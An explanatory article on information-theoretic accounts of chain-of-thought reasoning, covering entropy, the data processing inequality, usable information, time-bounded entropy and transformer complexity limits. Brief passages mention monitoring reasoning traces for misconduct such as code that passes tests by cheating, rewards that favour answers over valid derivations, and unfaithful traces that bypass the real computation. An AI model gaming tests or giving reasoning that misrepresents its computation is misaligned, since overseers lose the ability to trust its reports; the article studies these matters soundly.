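# Information-theoretic accounts of why chain-of-thought reasoning helps language models

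## Chain-of-thought reasoning and the measures of information applied to it

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before giving its final answer. This often improves its answers, especially on mathematics and other problems that take several steps. The model produces the steps from the question and what it learned in training, without any new observations of the world. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication over unreliable channels, provides measures of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Several groups of researchers have applied these measures to the written steps to explain where the improvement comes from.

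### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a passage, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. One such computation is called a forward pass. *An Introduction to Transformers* (Turner, 2023) describes the forward pass in a transformer, the network design that most language models use. Each token enters as a vector of numbers, which a stack of layers refines. In every layer, an attention step combines each vector with those of earlier tokens, and a second step then transforms each vector separately. At the end, a function called the softmax converts the vector at the last position into probabilities that add up to one.

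Each pass through the network yields a single token. To produce a text, the program picks one token from the network's output distribution, appends it to the passage and runs the network again on the longer passage. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, already uses this loop, in which the symbols generated so far become additional input for the next one. The program can draw the token at random from the distribution or take the most probable one; *Universal Transformers* (2018) mentions both as usual practice. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore takes about a thousand passes. Because no position attends to later ones, the vectors at earlier positions stay the same, and each new position can draw on all of them.

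Within one forward pass, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. A result computed in the last layers can return to the first layers only as a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes this point when it describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory.

The probability of a stretch of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. If a model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 1/2, and the second a probability of 1/4 given the first, the whole answer has a probability of 1/8.

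### From worked examples to trained reasoning

According to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Nye and colleagues had already experimented with intermediate computations, which they called scratchpads. Wei, Wang and colleagues then popularized chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Their prompts included a few solved problems with the reasoning written out. Their illustration asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 when the examples in the prompt show only questions and answers, but when they include reasoning, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answers 9.

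On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models that Wei and colleagues tested. It did little or nothing for problems with only one step. It also helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than they did without them.

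That size threshold concerned prompting, but models have since been trained to reason. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model with enhanced reasoning, in September 2024. A few months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described a training method in detail. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained by reinforcement learning. The model generated many attempts at each problem, and training made the attempts with higher reward more likely. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning and the answer were in their separate marked sections, but not on the quality of the reasoning.

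During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens per problem. The reasoning was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. It also used its large models to train several small ones that reason well, so a model does not have to be large to reason usefully. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that rewards of this kind favour reasoning that leads to correct answers but do not require it to be a valid derivation of them.

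*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) asks why reasoning improves a model's inferences even though it supplies no new data from the world. For example, a model asked to describe the climate of France's capital will probably do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris, although the name came from the model itself. The paper attributes the benefit to training text in which closely related facts appear together and distant ones seldom do. The improvement is more puzzling in information theory, because a basic theorem, the data processing inequality, rules out any gain in information from merely computing on data.

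### Entropy, information and loss

Suppose a question has four possible answers and someone has no idea which is right. If an outcome had probability p, learning that it occurred carries −log₂ p bits of surprise: 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter and none for a certainty. Entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits. If their probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits, because one answer is more likely than the others. Papers that use natural logarithms measure entropy in nats, and 2 bits are about 1.39 nats.

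Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once one knows Y. A hint that rules out two of the four answers leaves 1 bit. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2019) gives an equivalent example with playing cards. The suit of a random card has an entropy of 2 bits, and learning the card's colour leaves 1 bit.

A single message can raise uncertainty even when messages lower it on average. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" with probability 0.9, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits. One time in five, a message leaves the odds even, and otherwise it establishes that the answer is "yes". The first kind of message raises the uncertainty to 1 bit, but the average uncertainty after a message is only 0.2 bits. Similarly, a line of reasoning can leave a model less certain without being a bad line.

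Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The hint gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information about the suit, and so does the colour of the card. The number on the card gives none, because number and suit are independent, and mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the suit gives as much information about the colour as the colour does about the suit.

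Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|W) = H(X|W) − H(X|Y,W), measures how much Y tells someone about X when they already know W. A second hint that repeats the first adds 0 bits, while one that decides between the two remaining answers adds 1 bit. Prior knowledge can also make a message more informative, as Chodrow notes. If two fair coins are tossed, a report that they match carries no information about the first coin. For someone who has seen the second coin, the same report determines the first and provides 1 bit. Similarly, a line in a calculation such as "the two signs agree" does not determine either sign by itself, but it determines one sign when an earlier line has fixed the other.

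All these quantities assume that the true probabilities are known. Cross-entropy loss, by contrast, scores a predictor whose probabilities may be wrong. If the predictor gave the actual outcome a probability of q, its loss is −log₂ q. A predictor that spreads its probability evenly over the four answers has a loss of 2 bits whichever is right. One that assigns them 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 when they are in fact equally likely has an average loss of (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits. The extra 0.25 bits result from the wrong probabilities. The average loss can't be lower than the entropy, and it equals the entropy only when the predictor's probabilities are correct.

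Language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy loss, summed over the tokens of the training text, and experimenters can also compute this loss. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (Ton, Taufiq and Liu, 2024) trains a second model to predict the correct answer from partial reasoning, and defines the information gain of a step as the fall in that model's loss after the step. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 1/4 to 1/2, the gain is 1 bit. If it drops from 1/4 to 1/8, the gain is −1 bit. Mutual information is never negative, so the fall in loss equals it only on average, and only if the predictor's probabilities are correct. Usable information is defined to take the predictor's limits into account.

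### The correct answer and the model's answer

Q is the question, meaning everything the model receives before it starts to reason. Z is the trace, the text between the question and the final answer. A is the correct answer, and O is the output, the answer the model gives. I(A;Z|Q) is the information that the trace adds about the correct answer, for a reader who has the question and unlimited computation. I(O;Z|Q) is the information that the trace adds about the model's answer. These two quantities can differ widely.

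Imagine that someone draws a card, keeps it face down and asks a model for the suit. The model writes "this feels like a heart", or the same sentence with another suit, each with a probability of one quarter. It then answers with the suit it has just written. Before the trace, the output has an entropy of 2 bits; after it, none. So I(O;Z|Q) is 2 bits, the most it could be. I(A;Z|Q) is zero, because the words have no connection with the card, and the model is right one time in four. (For an arithmetic problem I(A;Z|Q) is zero even when the trace is flawless, since the question already determines the answer for a reader with unlimited computing power. This is the puzzle again, in symbols.)

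The gap is just as clear in a model's own probabilities. Suppose that, midway through the apple problem, a model gives a probability of 25% to each of four answers, including the correct answer, 9. It then makes a mistake and gives 97% to the answer 27 and 1% to each of the others. The entropy of its output falls from 2 bits to 0.24, so someone tracking only entropy would think the reasoning was converging well, but its loss on the correct answer rises from 2 bits to 6.64.

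Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that the entropy of a model's answer can fall without the correct answer becoming more probable. Entropy becomes a guide to correctness under the assumption in the title, that steps making the model more certain also raise the probability of the correct answer on average.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues could not test that condition directly, because estimating it at every step would have taken too much computation. They instead measured the correlation, along each trace, between the entropy of the model's answer and the surprisal of the correct answer. A positive value means that the model tends to give the correct answer a higher probability as it becomes more certain. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the correlation was −0.32 after general pretraining and 0.76 after instruction tuning. For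 Gemma-2-9B, it rose from −0.30 to 0.64. They conclude that the link comes from training on correct solutions rather than from next-token prediction itself.

Some of the paper's own results complicate this claim. Qwen2.5-14B had a correlation of 0.78 before any such training. On the algebra problems of MATH, a harder benchmark, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of −0.77, the lowest of the sixteen models. The paper attributes the failures on MATH to the problems being too hard for many of the models. This is plausible for small general-purpose models, but less so for one trained for reasoning.

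The choice between the two quantities depends on the study's purpose. Ton and colleagues want to find the step at which a solution goes wrong, so they need A. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, want to know whether someone who reads the trace can foresee misconduct, such as writing code that passes its tests by cheating. Misconduct is a property of O, so they need O. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) uses both, with separate symbols, in a lower bound on the probability that they disagree. Notation is inconsistent across the papers. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use A for the model's answer. Ton and colleagues use Y for the correct answer, while Anwar and colleagues use it for the property to be monitored.

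Even I(O;Z|Q) measures how much the trace helps predict the output once the question is known, not whether the trace causes the output. If the model always takes the most probable token, the question alone determines the trace. A reader who could work through the model's computation unaided would then learn nothing from the trace, so I(O;Z|Q) is zero, even though the output may depend on every line of it.

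The research addresses three questions. The first is what the written tokens supply that the model did not have before it wrote them. The second is how to measure this contribution in experiments, since the ideal quantities assume true probabilities and unlimited computation, and experiments have neither. The third is whether a trace that carries information about the output is also faithful, meaning that it describes the computation behind that output. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), reasoning is faithful if the question given to the model influences the output through the trace, and unfaithful if a direct path bypasses the trace. An unfaithful trace may still look plausible and correlate with the answer.

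## Why reasoning seems unable to add information, and how computation makes information usable

The data processing inequality applies when three variables form a chain. If someone computes Z from Y alone, with or without random draws, then Z cannot carry more information about a third variable X than Y does:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

For example, software that sharpens a blurred photograph can make a number plate easier to read, but it works only from the blurred pixels. If two plates are equally likely given those pixels, they are still equally likely given the sharpened image. A model likewise computes its reasoning trace from the question, so the theorem applies to reasoning too.

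### What the theorem implies for a trace

While a model answers, its weights stay fixed. It writes the trace Z from the question Q and from the random draws that pick the tokens, and those draws have no connection with the correct answer A. Someone who knows Q could therefore not predict the trace any better by learning A as well. Conditional mutual information is symmetric, so the trace does not help that person predict A either:

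H(A|Q,Z) = H(A|Q), and therefore I(A;Z|Q) = 0

In an arithmetic problem, H(A|Q) is already 0, so no text can lower it. For the face-down card, it is 2 bits, and the uncertainty remains 2 bits after any amount of reasoning.

A corollary in *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies this to a model that diagnoses a student's misconception in algebra. If two misconceptions lead to the same response, a longer trace cannot reveal which one the student has, but the student's written working or response to another problem could. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to each stage from prompt to output, and no stage can restore information lost at an earlier one. The prompt may omit context on which the answer depends, the model's internal representation may lose part of the prompt, and the output may lose part of the representation.

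Tools change the result only if they bring in outside information. A web search can supply a fact that the question left open. Running a program on the numbers in the question is more computation, so the theorem still applies.

The derivation also assumes a reader who knows everything the weights encode. Someone who doesn't know the capital of France can learn it from a trace that names Paris, so for that person the trace carries information even in the strict sense. But the model already has its weights, so the reader's lack of knowledge cannot explain why the model does better after writing the name.

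Repeated processing can even lose information. *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) considers debates between copies of a model and assumes that each round depends only on the round before. Under this assumption, the answers' information about the original evidence cannot increase, on average, from one round to the next. In one debate format, accuracy stayed at 88% of its baseline, while a score for how well the evidence supported the claims fell by 43%. Ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning avoids this loss because the question stays in the context. The question and the trace together carry I(A;Q) + I(A;Z|Q) = I(A;Q), the same amount as the question alone.

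### Accounts that credit the trace with information

Some papers nevertheless attribute the benefit of reasoning to a positive I(A;Z|Q). In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) define the effectiveness of a trace as the information it adds about the correct code beyond the task description. They show that a trace of L tokens from a vocabulary of N can add at most L log₂ N bits, or about 3,300 bits for 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. This upper bound holds for any text of that length, including text that adds no information about the code.

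A programming task has many correct solutions, so its description does not determine the code, and H(A|Q) is positive if A is the particular solution in the benchmark. The trace still adds no information about A, because a model that has only the description cannot find out which correct solution the benchmark contains.

Jin and colleagues also suggest that hallucinated reasoning may increase uncertainty about the code. Learning more can never increase entropy on average, but it can increase a model's loss, so their account makes sense if the uncertainty is that of the model writing the code. They do not estimate this uncertainty, and test their hypotheses mainly by measuring the share of programs that pass all tests on the first attempt. Most of the reasoning traces came from GPT-5-Mini or DeepSeek-R1, and may also have contained facts that the coding model's weights lacked.

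*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) starts from the same definition and estimates the quantity by feeding a model the correct answer token by token and recording the probabilities the model assigns. This measures that one model's loss. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026), the entropies come from the model's own distribution, so the quantity describes the output O and can be positive without contradicting the theorem.

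Liang, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Math*, a workshop paper of 2025, models reasoning as a chain from question to trace to answer. The abstract gives the claims without their derivations. One claim is that explicit reasoning lowers a bound on the error, which Liang obtains from the data processing inequality and Fano's inequality. Fano's inequality relates the remaining uncertainty to the probability of error e, when there are m possible answers:

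H(A|evidence) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(m − 1)

Here h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. With four possible answers, the minimum error rate is 75% when 2 bits of uncertainty remain and about 19% when 1 bit remains. A trace that removed one bit could therefore allow a much lower error rate, but would not guarantee it.

If "answer" in Liang's chain means the correct answer, however, the trace does not change the minimum. The chain implies that the question adds no information about the answer once the trace is known, so H(A|Q,Z) = H(A|Z). Because the model wrote the trace from the question, H(A|Q,Z) also equals H(A|Q). The answer is therefore as uncertain given the trace as it is given the question, and Fano's inequality gives the same minimum for both.

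If "answer" means the model's output, the Markov chain requires the output to depend on the question only through the trace, but ordinary models can look back at the question. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) enforces this requirement by hiding the question when the model answers, so the trace must carry everything about the question that the output reflects. This design makes the trace necessary, but it doesn't explain why a model that can still see the question would need one. A Fano argument is more promising when it starts from a limit on the model, such as the limit on how much a single pass can output in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025).

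A trace can lower the minimum error when its writer already knew the answer. Liang trains models on e-SNLI, a dataset in which each example has two sentences, a label for how they relate and an explanation. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) uses the same dataset and has ChatGPT write explanations after reading the label, so the explanations can reveal it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) treats such information partly as a defect, because a trace written backwards from the answer may be anchored to it.

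Liang's second tool is partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources carry about a target. Some of it is redundant, meaning that either source provides it. Some is unique to one source. The rest is synergistic, and only both sources together provide it, as when two coins determine whether they match. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses an identity that settles the matter for a trace and its question:

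I(A;Z|Q) = unique information in Z + synergy of Z and Q

No part can be negative, so if the left side is zero, the trace has no unique information about the correct answer and no synergy with the question. Any information it does have about the answer is redundant with the question.

This does not refute Liang, who reports strong synergy between reasoning and answers, which are a different pair of variables. It also does not affect *Interpreting Chain-of-thought Reasoning via Partial Information Decomposition*, in which Halder, Zhang and Dutta compare consecutive steps to find repetitive or incorrect ones. One step can contain more information about the answer than another even if the question determines both.

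The more plausible reading of Liang's synergy concerns training. *Position* (2026) describes a small model that learns from a larger one. Question and answer pairs alone do not reveal the rule the larger model applied, but its written reasoning can provide information about that rule. The unknown is therefore the rule rather than the answer to a given question. Liang's abstract reports that a training loss promoting synergy beat standard fine-tuning on e-SNLI. It also reports that arithmetic accuracy rose from 4% to 70% with one worked example in the prompt, and to as much as 90% with four. Those examples are part of Q, so they can teach the model a procedure before it writes anything.

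*Information-Theoretic Bounds on Multi-Step Reasoning*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop abstract, makes the stronger claim that the mutual information between inputs and outputs can be exponentially larger when reasoning steps mediate it than when it is direct. Taken literally, this cannot hold for a given question and its correct answer, because their mutual information is the same however anyone gets from one to the other.

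The claim can hold if it compares the outputs of two models. A yes-or-no output carries at most 1 bit about the question. If a reasoning model reaches that maximum and exceeds a direct model by a factor of 2²⁰, the direct model's output carries less than a millionth of a bit, so it is almost unrelated to the question. Such cases may exist, but the result would then measure how badly direct prediction fails.

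According to the same abstract, direct models need exponentially more training examples on some compositional tasks. This can be true without any increase in mutual information. Yang, Li and Wipf (2025) treat a related claim more fully in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, where they prove possibility and impossibility results for learning from demonstrations with and without intermediate steps.

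### Information for a limited reader

The explanation works in each of these cases once uncertainty is defined relative to a particular predictor. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a general definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They begin with an opponent's encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but an eavesdropper who cannot break the cipher learns almost nothing.

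Their definition starts with a predictive family V, the set of predictors that an observer may use. Each predictor f takes some side information x, or no side information (∅), and assigns probabilities to the possible values of y. The V-entropy is the lowest average loss that the family can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity without side information. The V-information from X to Y is the difference:

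I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, these quantities equal Shannon's. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, V-information is proportional to the R² of linear regression.

Xu and colleagues require the family V to satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If a predictor in V can produce some distribution for some input, V must also contain a predictor that produces that distribution for every input and when there is no input. An observer with side information can then always use the best guess that ignores it, so V-information is never negative.

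Without this option, information can increase an agent's loss. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) gives the example of an agent that expects two variables to match when they are independent. With four equally likely classes, the agent gives the matching class a probability of 2/5 and the other three 1/5 each. Its average loss rises from 2 bits to about 2.07. A language model with fixed weights may similarly be unable to disregard a misleading trace, which is why the step gains that Ton and colleagues measure can be negative.

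Xu and colleagues use RSA encryption as their main example. Given the public key, the encrypted text and the plain text determine each other, so they carry the same Shannon information about any label, such as the topic of the message. But if V is a class of ordinary language-processing functions, those functions can predict the topic well from the plain text and hardly at all from the encrypted text. Decryption therefore raises the V-information about the topic from about zero to a positive amount, even though it is only a computation on the encrypted text.

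With unlimited computation, an observer can make any prediction from the encrypted text that it could make from the decrypted text, because it can decrypt first. The data processing inequality fails here because a limited family V may contain the predictor for the plain text but not the combination of decryption and prediction. Someone else must then decrypt the text, or the observer must decrypt it as a separate operation and write down the result.

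For traces, one needs a version that takes the question as given:

I_V(Z→A|Q) = H_V(A|Q) − H_V(A|Q,Z)

*REV* (2022) applies a conditional measure of this kind to written explanations. Its baseline is a "vacuous" explanation that just combines the question and the label in a sentence, so the measure counts only what an explanation adds to them. Anwar and colleagues use V-information to explain why a monitor may detect misconduct better from the trace than from the output, even if the trace has less Shannon information about it.

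### The parity of three bits

Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1. The question asks for their parity, A = x₁ XOR x₂ XOR x₃, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. Let V contain all predictors that read at most two symbols of the text and assign probabilities using any function of those symbols.

A reader that can use only two symbols of the question can't predict the answer better than chance. If it sees x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the answer is 1 when x₃ = 0 and 0 when x₃ = 1, and both are equally likely. The same is true for any other pair. The V-entropy of the answer is 1 bit with or without the question, so the question contains 0 bits of usable information for this reader.

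Now the model writes z = x₁ XOR x₂. The reader can use z and x₃ to compute A = z XOR x₃ with certainty, so the V-entropy falls to 0 and the trace has added 1 bit of usable information. The Shannon information about the answer is unchanged, because the three bits determined the answer from the start.

| What the reader has | Uncertainty about A with unlimited computation | Uncertainty about A when reading two symbols |
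|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The trace z alone | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The question | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The question and the trace | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The second row shows that z is useless on its own, since the parity of two bits gives no information about the parity of three. Partial information decomposition would attribute the whole bit of information to the question.

Writing z also requires reading only two symbols, so the same limited system can carry out both operations in turn without help from a stronger computer. For 100 bits, it needs 98 written steps, each combining the running parity with the next bit. The usable information stays at 0 through the first 97 steps and rises to 1 bit at the 98th. A step can therefore be necessary even if it doesn't reduce the reader's uncertainty when it appears, which matters for any attempt to score steps individually.

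If z is wrong one time in ten, the usable information is about 0.53 bits. If z is wrong every time, it is 1 bit again, because the best predictor in V inverts z. A model that treated z as correct would then always answer incorrectly. V-information measures how well the best predictor in the family can use the trace, and a particular model may do worse.

The inequality still sets a ceiling on usable information. As long as V includes the correct base rates for the answers, the question and the trace together cannot provide more than I(A;Q). This ceiling is 1 bit in the parity example, so reasoning can help, but it is zero for the face-down card, so no trace can help any reader. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, take the same view of the theorem. They define an "accessible information" that depends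 on a computing budget, and present it as an addition to mutual information rather than a replacement.

### Limits on running time

A limit on running time is more realistic than a limit on how many symbols one reads. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on a running-time limit. It describes three apparent paradoxes, the first of which is that deterministic processes cannot increase information. AlphaZero, for example, learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone. Its algorithm is short, yet its trained network takes up megabytes. By Shannon's measure, and by measures based on the shortest program that produces an object, the training created almost no information.

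Finzi and colleagues consider all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X, and generate samples, within T computing steps. Among these they select the one that minimises the total length of a description of the data:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. For the selected program, this length is called epiplexity, and it measures the structure that an observer can extract within the time limit. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

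A pseudorandom generator shows how computation can increase time-bounded entropy. It expands a short random seed of k bits into n bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most k bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy rises by nearly n − k bits if such generators exist. Cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it. The epiplexity of the output stays close to constant because the output has no pattern that an efficient observer could learn.

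To see structure emerge as well, they trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, where every new cell depends on three cells of the previous row. The models received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. The three rules tested have almost equally short programs, but the results differed. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the row, and both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was high and epiplexity low. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the models extracted a good deal of structure.

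A useful trace reverses the effect of the pseudorandom generator, which makes simple data look random. The first row of the automaton determines the final row, but a reader without enough time to compute the final row is still uncertain about it. If a model wrote out each of the 48 rows, every cell would require only a simple lookup of three earlier cells. Finzi and colleagues did not run this variant, but they say the gap between a fixed depth of computation and the variable depth that chain-of-thought reasoning allows probably matters for machine learning.

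Their time-bounded measure also penalises long programs, including large tables of memorised answers, whereas V-information lets an observer choose the best predictor in the family without penalty, however intricate it is. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, also makes information depend on how much computation is available, and describes reasoning as making latent knowledge explicit.

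### Whether usable information explains the benefit

A sceptic may object that this account only renames the benefit of a trace. If V is defined as whatever a language model can predict in a single pass, then usable information rises by definition whenever the model's loss on the correct answer falls after a trace. It would then be circular to say that the trace helped because it made information usable. The same objection applies to the parity example, where the trace helps only because V is limited to readers of two symbols. If they could read three, the trace would add 0 bits of usable information.

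An older worry is also that information becomes subjective if it depends on the observer. Pimentel and Cotterell quote the cognitive scientists Gallistel and King, who found the subjectivity of a belief-based measure "deeply unsettling". Pimentel and Cotterell's own measure partly addresses this by averaging the agent's loss over the true distribution, so an agent cannot gain information merely by becoming more confident. The result still depends on which agent is chosen. Xu and colleagues see an advantage in having to state one's assumptions openly by specifying V, which is fair, though those assumptions can still be chosen to fit the result.

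The circularity disappears if something other than the observed gain, such as the architecture, determines V. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and theorists can prove, without looking at any traces, what such a network can compute in one pass. But these limits alone can leave V too large. Parity belongs to TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, so the usual theoretical limits do not rule it out for a transformer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless points to empirical evidence that transformers need written steps to solve it.

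Training narrows the family further, since a network may never learn a solution that it can represent. Finzi and colleagues mention that the family could be restricted to predictors that a given architecture and training procedure can reach. Pimentel and Cotterell include the amount of training data in their definition of information. Their agent starts with a prior and updates it on N examples, and its information is the fall in loss under its beliefs at that point. Under certain conditions, this converges to V-information as N grows. V-information does not depend on N, so it cannot distinguish a predictor that is impossible from one that needs more data to learn.

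Prystawski and colleagues' explanation fits this scheme well because, in their account, the training text determines which predictions a model can make directly. We can therefore predict which intermediate facts should help, and that a trace should be unnecessary when the question and answer often appeared together in that text.

If V is fixed beforehand, the account can predict which reasoning steps will add usable information. In the parity example, writing x₁ XOR x₂ in the trace adds 1 bit, while copying x₁ or writing a random digit adds 0 bits. A mere new name for the improvement in answers could not have predicted this difference. This reply to the sceptic works for tasks with a proven limit and for small models whose training data the researchers control, but nobody can write down V for a large commercial model. On a set of competition problems, usable information is so far just a measured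 fall in loss, and the term adds little for someone who already knows that reasoning improved the answers.

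## How much one forward pass can compute and carry

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps. The prediction comes from the last position, which can use only the information that attention brings there from the rest of the text. Both limits can help specify the predictive family V in advance.

### Serial steps

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and the task is to find their final order after n rearrangements applied in sequence. If each rearrangement can be made with an even number of swaps, mathematicians call this the word problem of the group A₅, which consists of the 60 such rearrangements of five objects. Someone who writes down the order of the cups after each move can work out the next order from just the previous one and the next move.

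*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of combining eight such moves. Combining them one at a time takes seven steps in sequence. Combining neighbouring pairs simultaneously, then pairs of the results, and so on, takes three steps, or log₂ n for n moves. If the order did not matter, as with turns of a dial, one very wide step could combine them all by counting how often each move occurs. A network with few layers could therefore add up the turns of a dial for a list of any length, but it should have too few layers to combine the cup moves once the list is long enough.

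Complexity theorists express such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output one bit. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A forward pass resembles a circuit of fixed depth, because a longer text makes the pass wider but adds no layers. The following classes recur in the literature. In the first three, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length n.

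| Class | What it allows | Example of a task within reach |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Fixed depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates | Adding two numbers |
| TC⁰ | Fixed depth, with majority gates as well, which can count | Parity, multiplication, sorting |
| NC¹ | Depth that grows with log n, with two inputs per gate | The cups |
| L | Memory that grows with log n | Keeping a count or a place in the text |
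| P | Running time polynomial in n | Working out the output of any given circuit |

Each class contains those above it. Mathematicians have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰, but not that NC¹ or even P is larger than TC⁰.

The complexity class of a single pass depends on the transformer's precision, the number of bits in each of its internal numbers. If precision grows with log n, a transformer can represent positions and counts, and its pass lies within TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, notes that essentially all known results for transformers without chain of thought tend to place them in TC⁰. With a constant number of bits, a transformer cannot count over a long text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that its pass then lies within AC⁰.

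Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show how written tokens extend this range. If the number of tokens grows only with log n, the transformer stays within L, and they know of no concrete problem where so few would help. With a number of tokens proportional to n, it can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The cups are such a machine, with 60 states. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

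In this construction, each token in the trace records one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. To produce the next token, the transformer adds up the recorded movements to find the machine's current position on the tape, then looks up what the machine last wrote there. The proof requires a slightly modified normalisation step and an idealised form of attention, so it does not apply directly to commercial models.

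Li and colleagues obtain a similar result for transformers with constant precision. Such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, however deep the circuit, if it writes T tokens. In their experiments, chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improved accuracy on combining permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, especially in networks with few layers.

He and colleagues measured the serial limit directly by training small transformers on the 60 rearrangements. During training, the networks received the correct running result at every position, but they had to compute each one in a single pass. Two layers could follow about 8 moves, four layers about 30 and eight layers about 110. Networks that wrote down every intermediate arrangement were right on lists of up to 128 moves, the longest in that comparison. Four-layer networks that wrote only every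 second arrangement did no better than chance. This failure probably comes from training rather than depth, because four layers can easily combine two moves at a time.

### How much of the input reaches the last position

Limited depth does not explain every failure. Language models that answer immediately do badly at deciding whether a long string of bits has more ones than zeros, even though a single majority gate can do this. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that attention can move only a little information accurately from one position to another, and models this limit mathematically as a bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO).

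Draw a line anywhere through the input. The text before it is the prefix and the text after it is the suffix. Attention in these models looks only backwards, so whatever the network computes over the prefix must be useful for every suffix that might follow. In a BAPO, three functions then produce the answer:

- f reads the whole prefix and passes on a summary of at most a bits. This number is the prefix bandwidth.
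- g knows the suffix and looks at each token of the prefix separately. It passes on at most b of them unchanged, with their positions. This number is the attention bandwidth.
- h computes the answer from the summary, the selected tokens and the suffix.

All three functions have unlimited computing power, so a BAPO can fail only because its communication is limited. A BAPO solves a problem if its answer is right for every input and every possible position of the dividing line. If g selects more than b tokens, the answer must be right whichever b of them arrive. A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed a and b are enough for inputs of any length, and BAPO-hard if the bandwidths have to grow with input length.

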